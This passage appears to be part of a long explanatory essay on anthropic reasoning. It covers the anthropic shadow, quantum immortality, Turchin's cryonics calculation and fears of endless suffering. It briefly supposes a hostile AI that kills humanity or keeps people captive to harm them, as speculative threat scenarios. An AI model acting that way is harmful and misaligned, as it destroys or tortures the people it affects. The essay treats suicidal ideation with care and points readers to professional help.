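The idea would be testable if it included an estimate of how much more often AI-slowing events should happen than forecasters expect. In May 2025, akarlin reported that the betting site Polymarket gave a 12% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of that year. If the shadow had doubled the chance to 24%, the absence of an invasion would multiply the odds in the idea's favour by 0.76 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.86. One year without an invasion is weak evidence, but the outcomes of many such forecasts could together settle the question.

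### The original anthropic shadow

Miller and Turchin borrowed their term from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), a paper about rare disasters such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists estimate the risks from how often such events have happened, but observers cannot find in their own planet's past a disaster that would have prevented them from existing. Ćirković and his colleagues conclude that these estimates are systematically too low.

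An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), illustrates the effect with a toy model. A model of this kind might have 100 planets, half of which suffer a certain disaster. Observers evolve on all 50 planets that escape it but on only 5 of the others. Of the 55 planets with observers, 5 (about 9%) have the disaster in their records, although the true rate was 50%. Observers who relied on their records would therefore underestimate the risk, which is a reason to be more careful, whereas the future anthropic shadow would be a reason to relax.

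In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) disputes even the original version. He agrees that we could not discover an event in our past that had permanently wiped out life on Earth, but he denies that this biases estimates based on the historical record. One reason to doubt the bias is that observers are more common where disasters are rare, so our existence may be evidence of low risk. God's coin raises the question of whether we may use our existence in this way.

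CERN's Large Hadron Collider broke down soon after starting up in September 2008, and some people joked that it had to, because a working collider would have destroyed the world and left nobody to notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, asked how many breakdowns it would take to make the joke believable. A commenter, Z. M. Davis, started with odds of a billion to one against a deadly collider, and assumed that observing a breakdown had a one in five chance if the collider was harmless and was nearly certain if it was deadly. Each breakdown then multiplies the odds that the collider is deadly by 5, and thirteen of them bring the odds to about even (5¹³ ≈ 1.2 billion).

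The "nearly 1" comes from renormalising on survival. A deadly collider is no more likely to break down than a harmless one, so without the renormalisation the chance is one in five either way, and thirteen breakdowns are evidence of bad engineering. The collider has since run for years without destroying anything.

Another commenter objected that if selection worked like this, we should find ourselves in a world where nobody had ever wanted a collider, because surviving there wouldn't take a string of coincidences. The objection is stronger against Turchin's idea that we are drawn from whole timelines. A timeline in which few people cared about building AI would be safer than one in which people raced to build it until a war stopped them.

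### Fedoras and deadly coins

A commenter on Miller and Turchin's essay, who had criticized the anthropic shadow at greater length elsewhere, argues that nobody would choose in advance to reason this way. For example, a coin with one harmless side and one fatal side is equally likely to be fair or safe, meaning that it always lands on the harmless side. It has landed harmlessly seven times. Someone who thinks she can learn nothing from having survived still gives each possibility 50%, so she puts the chance of death on the next toss at 25%.

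Now suppose she had to choose her forecasts before the first toss, and a friend will receive a reward for their accuracy even if she dies. Seven harmless tosses are certain with the safe coin and have a 1 in 128 chance with the fair one. After seven harmless tosses, the probability that the coin is fair is therefore 1/129, and the best forecast of death on the next toss is half that, or 1/258. Sticking to 25% would cost her friend money on average.

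This argument requires somebody who exists before the danger begins and can plan for it. People can plan for AI, but nobody was around to plan for the asteroids that struck before humans evolved. The argument therefore weakens the case for a future anthropic shadow more than it weakens the 2010 paper.

If someone repeatedly survived against enormous odds, the commenter would suspect that something was protecting her. Quantum immortality is one possible explanation, but he thinks it is an additional hypothesis with a very low starting probability and does not follow from many worlds. To show why, he invents "Quantum Fedoralessness". In this theory, a quantum coin gives you a fedora half the time, but you experience only the branches where you don't get one. If you have never received a fedora, your experience fits the theory, but nobody should believe it.

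Turchin replies that many worlds already guarantees a branch where you survive, whereas the fedora theory has no direct connection to physics. He also argues that after ten tosses, 1,023 versions of you have a fedora and only one doesn't, so you would be very unlikely to find yourself without one. In a fatal version of the game, the other 1,023 are dead, so you could only find yourself as the survivor.

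The reply leaves the main question open, because many worlds also guarantees a branch where you never receive a fedora. The two cases differ only in whether the other branches still contain you, and the two sides of the dispute about renormalising disagree about whether that difference justifies dropping those branches.

### One survivor or all of humanity

Some writers have used multiverse immortality to explain why there has been no nuclear war. Turchin rejects this because a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors who would remember it. An AI catastrophe could fail Tegmark's conditions for the same reason. It could also unfold over months or years while everyone knew what was happening. Its outcome could depend more on the difficulty of alignment than on quantum chance. Small quantum differences might still affect who builds which system and when, so some branches probably avoid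 the catastrophe. But the branches with the most surviving measure may be ones where it happened and killed most people.

Even guaranteed survival for you would do little for anyone else. Suppose AI spares everybody on 1 branch in 10,000 by measure, and on 1 in 100 it spares you but almost nobody else. If you count only the branches where you survive, the chance that humanity survived with you is still only about 1%. Every other person could make the same calculation about a different set of branches, so each of them could be "immortal" while humanity died out on nearly every branch.

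Turchin notes an exception for people who would live or die together. If the hull of a submarine fails, everyone on board dies, so a sailor who is sure to survive can be sure that her crewmates will too. He also suggests that living near a likely nuclear target could lower the observed probability of nuclear war. But moving there would only remove you from the branches where war happens, without preventing war on any of them.

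For humanity as a whole, Turchin proposes multiverse immortality as "plan D", after preventing catastrophes, surviving them in refuges, and leaving traces from which someone could later reconstruct humanity. He cites Phil Torres's observation that, whatever the danger, all of civilisation survives on some timelines. Turchin expects these timelines to outnumber those with a single survivor in the long run, which is plausible because a civilisation can renew itself, unlike a single person. But plan D doesn't save anyone who would otherwise have died, and if people neglected prevention because they relied on it, civilisation would survive on fewer timelines.

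Paul Almond, whose work Turchin discusses, imagined a whole civilisation staking its existence on getting a result it wants. Everyone would survive or die together, so no survivor would be left alone. Turchin objects that improbable survivors might owe their survival to something unpleasant, such as a hostile civilisation running them in a simulation. Almond also thought the practice might explain why we see no aliens, but Turchin doubts that every civilisation would take such a risk.

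In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Yvain points out a more basic flaw. Suppose CERN promises to fire a world-destroying collider one week after any major terrorist attack, and an attack will happen on one branch out of ten. Carrying out the promise destroys that branch. The people on the other nine were never going to suffer an attack, so they are no better off.

Turchin would also offer a bargain to a hostile AI that wants to use humanity's atoms for something else. The AI would kill everyone instantly with probability 0.99, and leave humanity unharmed or even act benevolently with probability 0.01. It would keep 99% of the value it expected from killing everyone, and humanity would gain collective quantum immortality.

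To anyone who counts all the branches, this is a 1% chance of survival, which is better than none. But an AI that can kill everyone has no obvious reason to give up even 1%, and humanity would have no way to enforce the agreement. Believing in quantum immortality would make humanity's position worse, because people who count only the branches they survive would feel just as safe with a one in a trillion chance and have no reason to hold out for 1%.

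## Branches of survival in lasting suffering

### Survival in ever worse health

David Lewis ended his 2001 lecture by warning people who accept many worlds that they should expect to live forever in an increasingly damaged state, which he called a "terrifying corollary". He begins in the usual way, by leaving out the branches where the observer dies, as a University of Manchester page on Lewis explains. According to Papineau, Lewis inferred that people need not take the risk of death into account in their decisions if quantum states never collapse. But by Bruce's arithmetic, a person who survives against the odds is probably injured. She then faces the next danger in worse health, survives that too, and never reaches an end. Lewis himself rejected many worlds, mainly because of its trouble with probability. The lecture was published in 2004, after his death.

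In *Should we fear quantum torment?*, the philosopher Aranyosi (2012) accepts that the observer should expect to survive but disputes what she should expect survival to be like. An observer has to be conscious, not just alive. Lewis considered the branching just before death, but Aranyosi considers the branching just before the loss of consciousness, which excludes branches where the observer falls into a coma as well as those where she dies. If a car is heading towards her, she should expect it to miss her, or at least not to hit her too hard. Aranyosi infers that the observer will usually not come close to death.

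His other two replies concern people whose brains are already damaged. One is that the worse the damage, the less a person can suffer. The other is that she is unlikely to remember the suffering, because amnesia follows a coma, and patients in a minimally conscious state have shown no memory of anything but their own names. In the long run, he expects a single brief, possibly painful moment of self-awareness instead of an eternity of suffering.

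The reply about memory is the least convincing, because pain hurts even if no one remembers it later. The other two apply only to harm that reduces consciousness. Turchin answers that people can remain fully conscious with cancer, depression, full-body paralysis or locked-in syndrome, in which a patient is awake but almost unable to move. Counting only conscious survivors therefore does not exclude people with these conditions.

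Even so, Turchin doubts that such a state would last for thousands of years. Surviving in a failing body becomes less and less likely over time, so eventually most of the remaining survivors will have been saved by something else, however far-fetched. Almond called this "low measure marginalization". Turchin's examples are aliens arriving with a cure, waking up in a simulation, and revival by a superintelligent AI. He also thinks people alive today have less to fear than earlier generations, because medical progress keeps adding branches where doctors can cure or relieve their illnesses.

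### Outliving a hostile AI

Low measure marginalization can also favour terrible outcomes. Turchin thinks an AI is very unlikely to keep people alive forever to harm them. But he writes that this could be one of the most probable ways to live almost forever in human form, because nearly everything else that might happen to a person ends in death. He concludes that multiverse immortality raises the subjective probability of such futures.

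An invented example shows how much this depends on the alternatives. Suppose an AI catastrophe might end in death, good survival or captivity, and captivity has a measure of 0.0001. In one version of the example, good survival has a measure of 0.1, and in another it has a measure of 0.00001.

| Measure of death | Measure of good survival | Measure of captivity | Captivity as a share of survival |
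|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8999 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | about 0.1% |
| 0.99989 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | about 91% |

In the first case, captivity has a measure of 0.01% and survival of any kind has 10.01%, so counting only the branches with survivors raises captivity's share to about 0.1%. In the second case, captivity has the same measure, but survival of any kind has only 0.011%, so captivity makes up about 91% of survival.

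Renormalising multiplies the probabilities of good survival and captivity by the same factor, so the odds between them don't change. They are 1,000 to 1 in favour of good survival in the first case and 10 to 1 against it in the second. How much a believer has to fear therefore depends on what an AI would do with the people it spared, which the many-worlds interpretation doesn't predict.

Turchin's argument also involves time. Suppose good survival starts out 1,000 times more likely than captivity, but 1% of people in good conditions die each year, compared with only 0.01% of captives. Captivity then becomes about 1% more likely each year relative to good survival, and the two are equally likely after roughly 700 years. This happens only if the hostile AI keeps people alive better than anyone does in the good futures. In an appendix to his preprint, Turchin expects the longest lives to depend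 on an advanced AI, whether benevolent or hostile. If both kinds preserve people equally well, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 however long the survivors live.

In October 2025, Turchin listed several ways a person might outlive an AI catastrophe:

- The AI breaks down or fails to kill her, and she lives on in the ruins, perhaps with a few others.
- It keeps her and some other people as hostages, for experiments or for a future bargain with aliens. Turchin thinks some of the best outcomes are possible here, since a hostage's life could be good.
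- It keeps many people alive in very bad conditions because of misalignment.
- She is rescued by something unexpected, such as aliens or a friendly AI that re-creates her in a distant part of the universe, or she wakes from a simulation or a dream.
- She becomes part of the AI, for example as an upload, a copy of her mind running on a computer.
- She has been living in an unfriendly AI's simulation all along, and it never shuts down completely.

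Turchin gives no probabilities, so the list doesn't show that the bad outcomes outweigh the good ones. The list also applies only to someone who has already seen the catastrophe begin and many people die. Turchin writes that anyone who hasn't is more likely to survive in a world where AI is aligned or doesn't exist. That person's position is closer to the first row of the table than to the second.

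Turchin also expects a survivor to be one of many, because any given person is more likely to be in a large group of survivors than in a small one. He guesses that about half of humanity would survive at first, though their numbers might then fall quickly. All this assumes the path-based view of identity. On the state-based view, worlds without any danger from AI carry even more weight, because most of the minds that believe they are that person live in them.

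### A personal fear and an s-risk

Turchin calls quantum immortality an s-risk because it would expose every sentient being to the possibility of endless suffering. But the size of an s-risk depends on how much suffering there is, and renormalising doesn't add any. Captivity has a measure of 0.0001 in both rows of the table. Someone who moves from the first case to the second becomes about 900 times more likely, in her own estimation, to end up a captive, but the number of captives and the amount they suffer stay the same. Her estimate rises because nearly all the good survival has gone, which would be a terrible loss of life but wouldn't increase suffering.

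An impartial agent, who gives everyone's suffering equal weight, should therefore use 0.0001 in both cases. Believers in quantum immortality can agree, because the immortalist in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* ignores branches only when judging her own future experience. She can expect to survive everything and still give the same estimate of s-risks as someone who rejects quantum immortality.

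Even Lewis's endless decline involves less suffering than it seems to when each year is weighted by the measure of the branches where the person survives. If a tenth of a dying person's measure survives each year, the total is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …, or about 1.1 years of illness. An s-risk requires something that keeps huge numbers of beings suffering on branches with substantial measure. A hostile AI might do that, but the same outcome with the same probability would be just as bad if there were only one world.

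### Turchin's case for cryonics

Cryonics is the preservation of a dead person at very low temperature, in the hope that future technology can revive her. Turchin thinks believers in quantum immortality should sign up, because it would give them good branches to survive on. In a preprint, he compares the options across a million possible timelines. Without cryonics, a person lives to 150 in one timeline, suffering, and dies earlier in all the others. If she signs up, she also wakes up in a good future in 10,000 of the timelines. He assigns values of −1,000,000 to eternal suffering, −1,000 to non-existence, +10,000 to revival and −1,000 to the price of signing up.

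If all the timelines count, doing nothing scores −1,000 − 1 = −1,001. Signing up scores −1,000 − 1 + 100 − 990 = −1,891, so it isn't worth the money. If only the timelines where she survives count, doing nothing makes her suffering certain, which scores −1,000,000. Signing up leaves 10,001 surviving timelines, and she is revived in all but one.

Turchin mistakenly scores this second option at −100. A 0.01% chance of losing 1,000,000 is an expected loss of 100, but he subtracts 10,000 and omits the price of 1,000. The correct total is 9,999 − 100 − 1,000, or about +8,900.

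| What counts | No cryonics | Cryonics |
|---|---|---|
| All timelines | −1,001 | −1,891 |
| Only timelines where she survives | −1,000,000 | about +8,900 |
| An even chance of either rule | about −500,500 | about +3,500 |

The published version of *Forever and Again* omits this calculation. It rates cryonics only in words, as "very good" if multiverse immortality is true and "neutral" if it is false.

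Correcting the mistake makes signing up look even better, but the result depends on renormalising and on Turchin's illustrative utilities. With these utilities, a credence of about 1 in 1,100 in the survivors-only rule would favour signing up, because the −1,000,000 assigned to eternal suffering outweighs everything else. Someone who counts all the timelines would also sign up if she valued revival at more than 99,000. If eternal suffering were infinitely bad, as the word "eternal" suggests, the calculation could not favour either option, since both leave one timeline of it.

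The published article has a simpler example. Suppose cryonics has a 0.1% chance of working, and a person has a one in a million chance of living until 2100 without it. Cryonics then worked in nearly all the branches where she is alive in 2100. Turchin's credence in multiverse immortality is 50%, so he concludes that it raises her chance of a successful revival to 50%. Cryonics still fails in 999 of every 1,000 branches, and Turchin adds that if she wants her friends to survive as well, she will have to help improve it.

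He also assumes that every revival is a good one. In the LessWrong discussion *If MWI is correct, should we expect to experience Quantum Torment?*, started by the user Furcas (2012), Yudkowsky recommended cryonics as protection and said he had signed up himself. He hoped a cryonics patient's last moments would lead to far more good futures than bad ones. He was less sure about everyone else. He wrote that anyone with enough computing power might simulate the minds of dying people and "rescue" them, and that not all the rescuers would be nice.

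The same could be true of whoever revives cryonics patients. If 100 of the 10,000 revivals in Turchin's example led to endless suffering, signing up would still reduce a believer's expected chance of such suffering from 100% to about 1%. But it would also raise the share of timelines containing that suffering from 1 in a million to 101 in a million.

### Frightened readers and the answers they received

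Furcas wrote of being terrified and asked for the truth instead of well-meaning lies. One commenter appealed to lost measure, as Mallah had, and replied that somebody who survives a hundred trials at even odds is "almost entirely dead" rather than immortal. Another asked readers to imagine that they were now suffering on a minute fraction of branches and were well on all the rest. If that doesn't worry you, he argued, it shouldn't worry you if the other branches end in death instead, since nothing on the bad branch has changed. Furcas answered that all the branches mattered, but that first-person experience mattered even more. This is again the disagreement about renormalising, which reassurance can't settle.

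In 2019, another LessWrong reader quoted Turchin's article, admitted to obsessing over the idea, and asked whether anyone considered such scenarios plausible. A commenter replied that even if you assume you will be alive in a million years, you should expect to get there by the fewest and smallest miracles. Revival after cryonics might require only one miracle, whereas lingering on the verge of death requires a new one every year.

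A small calculation supports him. Suppose a seriously ill woman dies within a year on 90% of her branches by measure, stays ill on 9% and recovers on 1%. After recovering, she never relapses and has a 1% chance of dying each year. The result depends on whether we pool all the survivors at the end or renormalise every year along each path, as in the puzzle about π and the coins.

| Time | Still ill, pooling all survivors | Still ill, following each path |
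|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 90% |
| 2 years | 43% | 81% |
| 3 years | 6% | 73% |
| 10 years | almost 0% | 35% |

She should expect to recover eventually on either method, though path-based believers may have to wait much longer. The calculation assumes that a lasting recovery is possible, which isn't true of old age without new medicine, so Lewis's corollary is harder to dismiss in that case. The reply also does little to answer the fear of captivity, because if an AI were deliberately keeping people alive, their survival wouldn't depend on an unlikely event every year.

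Another participant in the 2019 discussion had once been so frightened by the idea that he bought insurance to pay for cryonics, but he no longer worried about it. He argued that the capacity for pain would decay, because improbable survival requires only the few brain circuits that consciousness depends on. Everything else would break down as usual, including the nerves and brain regions that produce pain. He thought this would feel like going under anaesthesia without ever quite losing consciousness. His argument is more plausible for a slowly dying brain than for chronic illness, and it doesn't apply if an AI keeps the brain in good repair.

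Turchin also wrote in the discussion that he understood the reader's feelings, because he had been excited by quantum immortality at first and then realised that it implied the possibility of eternal suffering. He now thought this unlikely, since technologies to extend life and reduce pain would probably arrive within a century. If civilisation collapsed first, he expected aliens or the owners of a simulation to bring relief eventually, though this is as speculative as the fear of eternal suffering.

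He also warned the reader that thoughts about non-existence can be a form of suicidal ideation. He wrote that he had had such thoughts himself and was happy that they were in the past, and he advised the reader to seek professional help if the thoughts persisted. Another post used quantum immortality as an argument against suicide. A commenter there pointed out that the case against suicide doesn't need quantum immortality, and that a person in an acute crisis may be unable to follow abstract reasoning and needs a different kind of help.
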